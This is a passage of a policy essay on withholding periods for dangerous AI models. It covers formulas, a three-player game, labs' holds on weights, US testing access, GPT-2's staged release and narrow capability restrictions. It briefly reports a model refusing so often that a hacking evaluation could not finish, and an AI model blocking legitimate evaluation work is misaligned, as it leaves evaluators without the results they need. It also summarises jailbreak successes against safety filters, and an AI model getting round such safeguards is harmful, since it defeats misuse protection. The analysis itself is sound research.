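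The 63-day figure may also be too low for difficult flaws. Mosk examined flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had reported to the firms in Project Glasswing. Before those firms had Mythos Preview, a typical fix took about 110 days, and they fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days. With *m* at 110, the best flexible plan lengthens to 116 days, while the best fixed date moves slightly earlier, to day 69.

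### Changing the shape of the harm

The formula assumes that the harm falls quickly at first and then more slowly, which is reasonable if defenders repair the worst flaws first. In Faghani's queue, though, an overloaded team repairs a fixed number of flaws each week and may not pick the worst.

In the earlier example, there are 200 equally dangerous flaws and a team fixes five a week. Each of its 280 days of work removes the same amount of harm, worth 1.125 days of delay. Each day of waiting is slightly better than break-even, so a developer with a flexible plan should wait the full 280 days. One with a fixed date should choose day 19, because by then there is an 11% chance that an equal model has appeared, which cancels that margin. If the work took 330 days, neither developer should wait. Near the break-even point, a small change in the assumptions can shift the best withholding period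 by months.

A vaccine is a more extreme case, because it prevents no harm until people receive it. If that takes 330 days and rivals catch up at the same rate as in hacking, the head start has only a 14% chance of lasting long enough. Under a flexible plan, waiting is worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent is greater than the harm from 1,054 days of delay. A pandemic could easily do that much harm, but the head start would probably end before people received the vaccine.

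Some harm may also be impossible to remove in time, because programmers keep adding new flaws to software and some equipment will never get a patch. If a third of *H* is permanent, waiting can reduce only the other two thirds, and the best flexible plan shortens from 101 days to 76.

Safeguards shorten the wait much more. If they block half of all misuse after release, the release adds only half as much harm, and the best flexible plan is to wait 58 days. If they block 80%, the developer should release immediately. The defenders' work is still useful then, because an equivalent open-weight model will eventually come out without those safeguards.

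This supports withholding a model's dangerous abilities separately from the rest. If restricting only the hacking abilities gives up a tenth as much benefit as withholding the whole model, the best flexible plan withholds those abilities for 246 days, though an equally capable open model would probably end the restriction sooner. The rest of the model could be released as soon as the safeguards work.

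A developer that counts only part of the harm, like the vendors in the theory of disclosure deadlines, will choose too short a period. If it counts a quarter of the harm but bears the full delay cost, it would plan to wait 14 days instead of 101.

All of this assumes that attackers would otherwise have used the flaws defenders fix, and the evidence for that is still thin. Mosk finds that the number of Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers used within a month did not change. The share fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting.

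Those extra flaws could still have become dangerous. A widely used scoring system rated them just as likely to be exploited as earlier flaws, and attackers did not have Mythos Preview to search for them. Many of the attacks in Mosk's data also relied on flaws that attackers had probably found before Glasswing began. If early access prevents attacks, the number of attacks should fall later, but Mosk's data end in October 2026.

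### *The Oracle's Gambit*

Landolt and colleagues calculate a withholding period from a game with three players: a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and decides how many weeks to withhold its new model from the attacker. The defender and the attacker then compete over one or more software flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

The defender goes through the usual steps from finding a flaw to shipping a patch. The patch then spreads to users over nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, and can use it every week from then on. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by studying the patch.

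Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. Its chance of success depends on the step and on the AI model it has. An attack does damage equal to the share of users who don't yet have the patch. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week, so each side always makes its best move given what will follow. The laboratory then picks the policy that leaves the defender best off after the delay cost is subtracted.

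They call release to defenders first a pre-release. Under this and their other two policies, their success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Mythos Preview, imply these average times for a single flaw, if neither side takes a short cut:

| Policy | Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks to a working attack | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
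| Public release | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Pre-release | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Public release speeds up both sides but puts the attacker three weeks ahead. An embargo leaves the attacker a week and a half ahead and causes the greatest loss from delay. The pre-release is the only option in which the defender usually finishes first.

The same arithmetic helps explain why better models make attacks more frequent when attackers and defenders both have them. With GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks, and the attacker would finish an attack after about 39. By Opus 4.5, the attacker would finish slightly before the defender.

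With two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is to withhold Mythos Preview from attackers for 24 rounds, or 168 days. Attack frequency falls by about a fifth, from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. The defender gains 3.48 units, while the delay causes a loss of 1.2. Waiting longer would add little, since keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 throughout would raise the gain only to about 3.75. With one flaw, the best period is 12 rounds, or 84 days.

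The calculation is most sensitive to how well the defender writes and tests patches, which is consistent with the backlog among open-source maintainers. A model that tested patches reliably might help defenders more than one that found flaws faster.

### How much weight 168 days can bear

The game's success rates came from a panel of five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, all played by one language model, GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues varied the rates at random, within the range of the panel's disagreement, in 150 trials that each involved one flaw. A pre-release was best in 95% of the trials for Mythos Preview, usually with a period of nine to 15 weeks. But five roles played by the same model can easily share a mistake, and the trials would not reveal it.

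The value chosen for the delay cost has even less support. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and found that an intermediate period is best only within a certain band. They picked a value inside that band, 0.05 units a week, so they could not learn from the game whether the real delay cost makes an intermediate period best. They say that the length of the period depends on this choice and that they have identified a strategy, not a precise duration.

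The paper's cost of delay is lower than in the illustrative formula. The defender's largest possible gain, 3.75 units, equals the cost of 75 weeks (525 days) of delay, compared with 315 days in the illustration. Putting 525 days into the formula gives a flexible plan of 134 days, which accounts for about half of the difference between 101 and 168 days.

The number of flaws matters just as much, since going from one to two doubles the period. Each side can take only one step a week, so a second flaw greatly lengthens the defender's work. The game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws, whereas Glasswing found thousands, with many teams working on them at once. There is little reason to think that either 84 or 168 days is the right period for that situation.

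The game also wrongly treats the 63-day average as the time a shipped patch takes to reach everyone. Because patches spread at a steady pace in the game, the average user would have the patch after about 32 days, twice as fast as the average implies.

The calculation's most important omission is that attackers may not have to wait for the laboratory to release the new model. They could steal it, train their own or download an equivalent. The 168-day period is about five and a half months, in the middle of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for open-weight models. If an equivalent arrives after four months, the last six weeks or so of withholding protect very little, but if it arrives after seven, the whole period gives protection.

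Commey allows for this by working out the chance that a defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly or daily rate *μ* and attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, the chance for a period of length *t* is:

*μ*/(*μ* + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + λ)*t*))

If defenders take 63 days on average and attackers take 165, the chance is 58% with a 73-day period, 65% with 101 days and 71% with 168 days. The last 67 days of Landolt and colleagues' 168-day period add about six percentage points. No period can raise the chance above 72%.

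In Commey's own baseline, the best period is 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation. Attackers in that baseline need more than a year on average to find a substitute, and little is lost by waiting. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards does almost as well. Commey proves that the best period shrinks towards zero as attackers find substitutes faster, provided that the head start is the only benefit of waiting.

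The formula may overstate the threat from rivals because it treats an equal open model as just as likely to appear tomorrow as in five months, while the measured lags are all at least several months. If developers could rely on AISI's range, no equal open model would arrive within 101 days, and the best fixed release date would also be day 101. They can't fully rely on it, because a model could be stolen sooner and the lag has been shrinking. A period of roughly 10 to 15 weeks fits these inputs better than 24 weeks does, but that result depends heavily on the invented value of *H*/*c*.

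### Waiting in order to learn

So far, the benefit of waiting has been that it gives defenders time to make repairs. Waiting can also help the developer find out whether the model is dangerous at all, which matters most when the developer can't reverse the release.

Suppose releasing a model has a value of 10 if it is benign and −30 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 0.2. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting reduces the value by 1, but the developer learns whether the model is harmful and can release it only if it is benign. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Releasing the model now is better than never releasing it, but waiting is better still by 5, a difference economists call the option value of waiting.

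If the developer can revoke access as soon as harm appears, the loss might be only 3. Releasing now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, which is more than waiting is worth. The two options are equal when the loss is 5. A developer can therefore be better off delaying a model if it plans to publish the weights, but releasing the same model immediately if it plans to offer it as a hosted service.

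Waiting can be worthwhile even if testing during the wait would miss some harmful models. If the tests would catch half of them, waiting is worth 4, twice as much as releasing now. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the tests would catch fewer than one in six. Without any testing, waiting only delays the benefits of release.

The option to wait can also be valuable when a rival might release first. Let *p* be the chance that someone else irreversibly releases an equivalent during the wait, with the same gains and losses for society. Waiting is then worth 7 − 6*p*, which beats immediate release unless *p* is above five sixths. A rival is unlikely to appear during a few weeks of testing, but could well appear during a year of it.

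Only some delays create an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, cites research that treats a decision made in stages as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a real decision still to make. A developer that will release on day 90 whatever its tests find has no decision left to make. The delay may still give defenders a head start, but the developer can't justify it as waiting for evidence.

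### Learning before adopting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt the technology in a few industries first and in more later.

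Their most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly when the potential damage is large. A mistake does more damage when the technology is more powerful, and future output grows so quickly that a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. In their example, complete adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

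These periods result from how slowly society learns about the risk. In the calculation, society starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Under these assumptions, six months without a disaster lower that belief only to 19.6%, and 20 years without one lower it to about 8%. A developer that withholds a model for a few months therefore needs to test it, because it would learn almost nothing from the absence of bad news alone.

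They also find that companies adopt new technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage. Industry-specific taxes would correct this, but setting them requires a lot of information. A simpler rule would bar the most dangerous uses until a set date and allow the rest. This resembles releasing an AI model with its hacking abilities restricted, although their analysis covers whole industries, not individual AI models.

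In their model, society learns about a technology's harms even if nobody uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use the technology. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not how students will study after years of relying on it. Delaying release would also delay the discovery of such harms.

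In a two-year version of his model, suppose AI brings 1 unit of benefit a year but also does 3 units of damage a year if it is harmful, and there is a 35% chance that it is. Over one year, full adoption loses 0.05 on average. If adoption is reversible and full use reveals any harm by the end of the first year, full adoption is worth 0.60 on average over two years, because society keeps the technology for the second year only if it is safe.

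If adoption is irreversible, full adoption loses 0.10 over the two years. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the scale of adoption, so partial use can still reveal a harm. Starting at 43% of full scale and expanding only if no harm appears is worth 0.10. Irreversibility therefore makes a regulator more cautious if they expect AI to be beneficial, but a mildly pessimistic regulator may still want a limited trial.

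Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less about caution than about where information on a model's harms comes from. For hacking, a laboratory can learn a lot before release by measuring whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but it can't measure how many criminals will use the model or how quickly companies will respond. A trial with vetted defenders doesn't settle that either, since they are the people least likely to misuse the model. Releasing a hosted version to more people would provide more information, but partly because some of them would use it to harm others. I would accept that for a model whose likely harms are modest and quick to detect, but not for one that might help someone start a pandemic.

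Regulators also often can't know in advance what companies will learn, how quickly, or whether they can learn it at all, as *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) describes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for a rule that works despite this uncertainty, in a model where society learns both from using a technology and from the passage of time. It recommends that the regulator limit how far a company may expand the technology at each date, and adjust that limit as evidence arrives.

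They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator knows neither how a company learns nor exactly what it wants. A company that receives bad news can still go slower than the limit. This is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, so it is credible, as a disclosure deadline has to be. The rule still works if harms become easier to prevent over time, as they do when defenders use a head start to repair their systems.

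For a hosted model, the limit could apply to the number of users or to the abilities each group may use, and the regulator could raise it every few weeks. Publishing the weights gives everyone full access at once, so the regulator would have to learn what it needs beforehand, from laboratory tests and from the hosted version.

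## How withholding periods have been set in practice

Most periods that developers and governments have chosen are shorter than the 10 to 15 weeks that suited the illustrative inputs in the last section. Some periods end on a date announced beforehand, some when the developer decides it has met a condition, and some in stages.

| Case | Length | What sets the end |
|---|---|---|
| Largest version of GPT-2 (2019) | 264 days | The last of four stages |
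| Public access to a model of Claude Mythos Preview's class (2026) | 63 days | Anthropic's decision, with new safeguards |
| Suspension of two Claude models (June 2026) | 19 days | US export controls |
| Kimi K3's weights (July 2026) | 10 or 11 days | Announced date |
| GLM-5.3's weights (August 2026) | 14 days | Announced date |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (October 2026) | About 12 days | Announced date |
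| US government access before a release | Up to 30 days | Release date |
| Anthropic's use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days | Fixed period |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| General release of new frontier Claude models | Open since November 2026 | Better misuse filters |

### Fixed dates

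On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios, the company planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, while selected security partners tried it in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights on August 28.

Z.ai withheld only the weights of GLM-5.3. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) notes that anyone could use the model through Z.ai's service, with subscriptions from $18 a month, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai's partners therefore had little head start over an attacker who could pay for a subscription, although Z.ai could monitor its customers and block some of them.

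Two weeks is also very little time to fix flaws. Under the last section's formula, defenders remove only 20% of the harm in 14 days if a flaw takes an average of 63 days to fix. Z.ai said on the day of the announcement that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

The hold makes more sense as time for testing, if a bad result could have stopped the release. Z.ai had already announced the date, which would have made stopping awkward. It also published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3-Flash, before the two weeks were over, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The smaller model may be much less capable at hacking, but withholding one model achieves less if the developer releases the weights of a close relative in the meantime.

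After the release, Z.ai had only its licence to rely on, which a criminal gang would ignore. According to its announcement, Z.ai requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, which covers a few cloud companies.

Moonshot AI has twice published a model's weights less than two weeks after first offering the model on its own servers. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on November 5.

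A gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights helps the developer commercially, whether or not it improves safety, because the developer is the only seller until the weights come out. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. Outsiders can use the gap too. UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking tests of K3 on July 23, four days before the weights were due, when Moonshot could still have reconsidered the release.

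Elon Musk's xAI has used much longer delays. In August 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, and Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, a year after Grok 3's launch. It is unclear whether xAI met that date, which nobody outside the company could enforce. Such a late release poses little danger, because open-weight models usually match the frontier well within a year. A company can therefore sell a model while it is new and release the weights once they have little commercial value left.

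A fixed date is easy to check and plan around, which is also the main strength of the 90-day rule for software flaws. But the developer still decides when the period starts and how long it lasts, and can pick a length that suits its sales. The date can also arrive before defenders are ready, or after a rival has made the wait pointless.

### The US government's 30 days

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer could follow the framework and give the government much less time.

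The full 30 days would be generous by recent standards. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used Claude to collect the published figures and checked some of them by hand. The British institute AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. In the best recent case, METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is about the number in 30 calendar days.

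However, government testing gives most defenders no head start. Officials may learn that a model can break into hospital networks, but hospitals gain nothing from that knowledge unless somebody warns them or lets their suppliers use the model. Officials use the 30 days mainly to learn about a model before release, and defenders need a separate period to act on the results.

The government soon showed that it could restrict access to models without developers' cooperation. The Commerce Department's export controls of June 12 forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for everyone until July 1. Defenders who had been using the models lost access too, so the suspension resembled the embargo in Landolt and colleagues' game.

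Lawfare reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

A government, unlike a single developer, can make all the companies in its country wait for the same length of time. In the payoff table for two competing developers, a rule that binds both would leave each better off. An order against only one company leaves that company worse off, because its customers can move to a rival. If the rules are secret, neither developers nor defenders know how much time they will have.

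Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk, using a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. Lifland still prefers government review to leaving companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

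According to The Next Web, the voluntary framework also leaves out open-weight models. This is a serious gap, because a review before release matters most when nobody can reverse the release. The same article describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of the dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test.

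The gap matters less when the framework is used to provide warnings. New abilities have mostly appeared in closed models first, so a government that tests only those still learns what open models will probably be able to do some months later. The government also has little power over when a Chinese company publishes its weights. But American companies publish weights too, and there is no obvious reason to exempt them.

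### Anthropic's conditions

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced three measures that news reports sometimes conflated. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It postponed training its next model. It also adopted, as an experiment, the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

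The pause on releases has no end date and lasts until Anthropic has better filters against misuse, so the length of the wait depends on what would make a release safer. Anthropic doesn't have to wait 90 days if the filters are ready in three weeks, and it has no deadline that would make it release too early if they take six months.

The training delay works in a similar way after its first six weeks. Amodei said the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The weakness is that Anthropic judges its own progress. A company under pressure from a rival may quickly decide that it is satisfied. It could also keep a condition unmet for as long as secrecy is profitable, for example if the withheld model is speeding up the company's research.

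Outside checks would help with both problems. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees, and they could report whether the filters have improved. It would help more if the company also said in advance which test the filters had to pass.

The pause may not have cost Anthropic much so far. Its current models remain on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A one-day rise is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have expected a large loss. The cost will grow if rivals release better models during the pause.

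The other two measures slow the development of AI more than its release, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has estimated their effects with a forecasting model:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model, as Amodei proposes for all developers | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

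The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay happens once, and the company's other research continues during it. But a waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects add up.

Anthropic has put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, but developers can still make large gains through post-training. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write attacks, post-training alone raised the score from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3, both recent Chinese models.

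Lifland's figures for the waiting periods are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. Lifland also assumes the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Anthropic's covers only models that advance the frontier. A company that wanted to avoid waiting could release many modest upgrades and say none qualified. The estimate for the training delay does not measure the delay's main purpose. Anthropic says it wants the time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. According to Rojas, it has moved more than 100 technical staff to such work from the teams that advance its models. If they succeed, the six weeks may be worth far more than a two-day postponement.

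Moonshot has adopted a release condition that depends on its competitors' models. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This condition is more specific than most companies' promises, but the comparison uses Moonshot's own test, which outsiders can't check.

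Under Moonshot's condition, a closed model's release also counts as proof that the world is ready for an open one, although the closed model's developer can block misuse and withdraw the model. If closed developers release sooner, Moonshot can publish weights sooner too.

Combining a minimum withholding period with a release condition can address the weaknesses of each. The developer can't declare success after a few days, and it doesn't have to release a model that isn't ready when the period ends. Anthropic's training delay already combines the two. A third term could be the review suggested earlier, triggered when an equally capable open model becomes available.

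### GPT-2's four stages

OpenAI tried staged access in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. In February it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. OpenAI alone decided when to release each version. Between releases, it watched for misuse and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions.

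*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from OpenAI's language model out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72, and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The last stage of the release therefore added little to the model's power to deceive. OpenAI could know this before the final release, whereas a developer that releases its full model at once has no such comparison.

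Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's writing, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other methods. But by November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Other groups replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them, and that month two recent graduates published their own copy of the largest version. OpenAI withheld its own largest version for another two and a half months. This was an example of the diffusion lag, although anyone who wanted the copy had to know it existed.

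Misuse may have been absent because the staged release gave people time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The 2019 evidence isn't enough to tell which, but the second explanation seems more likely, since far better models have been freely available for years without the widespread harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2. OpenAI was still right to release the model in stages, because it could not have known the outcome in advance.

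Releasing versions of a model from smallest to largest works best when each is only slightly more dangerous than the last. That is harder to count on now. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws but did not intend such a large jump in its ability to exploit them.

Developers now usually release one model to successive groups of users instead. In June 2026 BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked governments to support this approach. *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* proposes a voluntary process for models that are substantially better than others on the market at finding and exploiting flaws. BSA cites Project Glasswing as an example, but argues that case-by-case arrangements won't be enough as more models reach this level. It wants one process with published criteria, clear roles and coordination between countries.

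Published criteria would be an improvement, because a developer that picks the early users in private can favour its customers and partners. But BSA doesn't say how long a phase should last or what should end it. Its proposal would also give the strongest tools first to the most capable defenders. BSA's members would probably benefit from that, and there is a good case for it, since one repaired program can protect millions of users. The hospitals and water companies that Ee and Kraprayoon worry about would get access later, when less of the head start remained.

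Vetting can also fail without the developer noticing. The British cyber agency found in the autumn that attackers were buying resold access to models, and each new group of users gives them more accounts to buy or steal. A developer that widens access in stages needs to check for resold and stolen accounts before each step, because good behavior by honest users doesn't show that attackers lack access.

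### Restricting less for longer

Patent theory suggests that a long, narrow restriction can do less harm than a short, broad one. This may apply well to AI models, because most of their uses don't involve hacking or weapons. Withholding a model's help with essays and spreadsheets makes a restriction more harmful without protecting anyone.

In the last section's illustration, withholding a whole model for up to 101 days leaves a total loss, from delay and remaining harm, equal to 187 days of delay. Suppose the developer instead restricts only the hacking abilities, for up to 246 days, and each day of restriction causes a tenth of the loss caused by delaying the whole model for a day. The total loss then falls to about 100 days if the restriction works perfectly, or about 146 days if it stops 80% of misuse.

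Withholding the whole model and imposing a narrow restriction are equally good policies when the restriction stops about 62% of misuse. If it stops less, withholding the whole model is better, assuming nobody steals it.

For closed models, the evidence is fairly good but mixed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that check the prompts to a Claude model and its answers to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Across 10,000 test jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but raised computing costs by about a quarter.

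Anthropic then challenged the public to break the system. Within a week, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any question. A narrow restriction can therefore stop most attempts and still fail against a few determined people. That may be good enough for hacking, where many attackers each do limited damage, but even one success could be too many when the risk is a weapon that could start a pandemic.

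Not every company's filters are this strong. Researchers at the non-profit Far.ai got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. The developer of a closed model can fix such weaknesses once it hears of them. It will have to keep doing so, because people, like Gallini's imitators, will try harder to get around a longer restriction.

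A developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters, because users can remove them. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. The share of attempts that succeed is not the same as the share of misuse, but safeguards that weak are unlikely to reach the 62% mark.

The alternative is to keep the dangerous ability out of the model in the first place. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by removing security-related data from two stages of its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

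| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts undid only a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model still scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so users lost little, but the restriction also achieved little. AISI later found the released model about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks. According to Maier, Moonshot had not set out to train a model for hacking. Much of the ability seems to come with learning to program, and a developer can't remove programming skill without ruining the product.

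Biology looks more promising. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the data they used to train small models from scratch. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted relearning the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt, and an AI agent with a search engine may be able to find some of it. Even so, a developer could publish the weights of such a model without waiting for a vaccine, though it would still have to withhold any hacking abilities until software defenders had time to prepare.

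## Withholding research findings instead of models

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they would not publish their methods. They were withholding a research result, which is harder to control than a model, as well as the models themselves.

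A company can cut off access to a model it hosts, but it cannot stop people who have read a research finding from using it or passing it on. Published weights cannot be recalled either, but running a large model requires expensive hardware, while some findings can be used by anyone who understands them.

Someone else may also discover the same mathematical weakness and keep quiet about it, whereas the release of an equivalent open-weight model shows everyone that the head start is over. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, so a third discovery is quite plausible. Estimates of how often people rediscover software flaws already varied widely before researchers began using AI to look for them.

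Defenders often need the same details as attackers. A company that screens DNA orders has to see examples of what its software misses, and those examples would also show an attacker what to order. Details are easier to withhold in cryptography because a bank can replace a weak encryption method without knowing how the attack on it works.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research prevents more misuse than it enables. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed arguments from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. One of the students who copied the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a vulnerability.

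Their framework compares what a publication adds to attackers' abilities with what it adds to defenders'. It leaves out the other benefits of open science. These are the main factors:

| Factor | Publication favours defenders when |
|---|---|
| Who would get the knowledge anyway | Attackers would find it or share it among themselves, but defenders would not |
| Ability to use it | Attackers can't understand it, or lack other things they need |
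| Transferability | Knowing the attack helps people build a defence |
| People looking for a solution | Publication brings in many more of them |
| Existence of a good solution | A small change removes the weakness |
| Cost of spreading the solution | One organisation can impose it, or users adopt it easily |

Published research most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Who benefits also depends on what the researchers release. A theoretical insight helps experts, working code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training.

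Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. They weigh against publishing flaws in locks, which are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which can be even harder to change than locks. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can remove people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

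They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Some safety frameworks invite the same excuse by letting a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does.

Software looks less favourable to disclosure now than it did in 2020, because maintainers can't keep up with reports and attackers can learn from a patch within hours. AI has also moved both ends of the Goldilocks zone. It helps less skilled attackers apply a technical paper, so publication is useful to more of them, but it also helps skilled attackers make the discovery without it.

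### Two biological embargoes

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. They published the discovery but withheld the gene sequence, which might have helped someone produce the toxin, until there was a treatment.

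The sequence stayed secret for about 14 months. A team led by the US Food and Drug Administration published the genome in December 2014. In 2015, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it completely.

By Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, withholding the sequence was reasonable in 2013. Publishing it would have given an attacker part of a recipe, while doctors seemed to have no treatment and developing one could have taken years. In fact, an existing treatment worked, but the secrecy made it harder for other scientists to discover this. Sending the bacteria to several trusted laboratories at the start would probably have exposed the mistake sooner without revealing anything more to the public.

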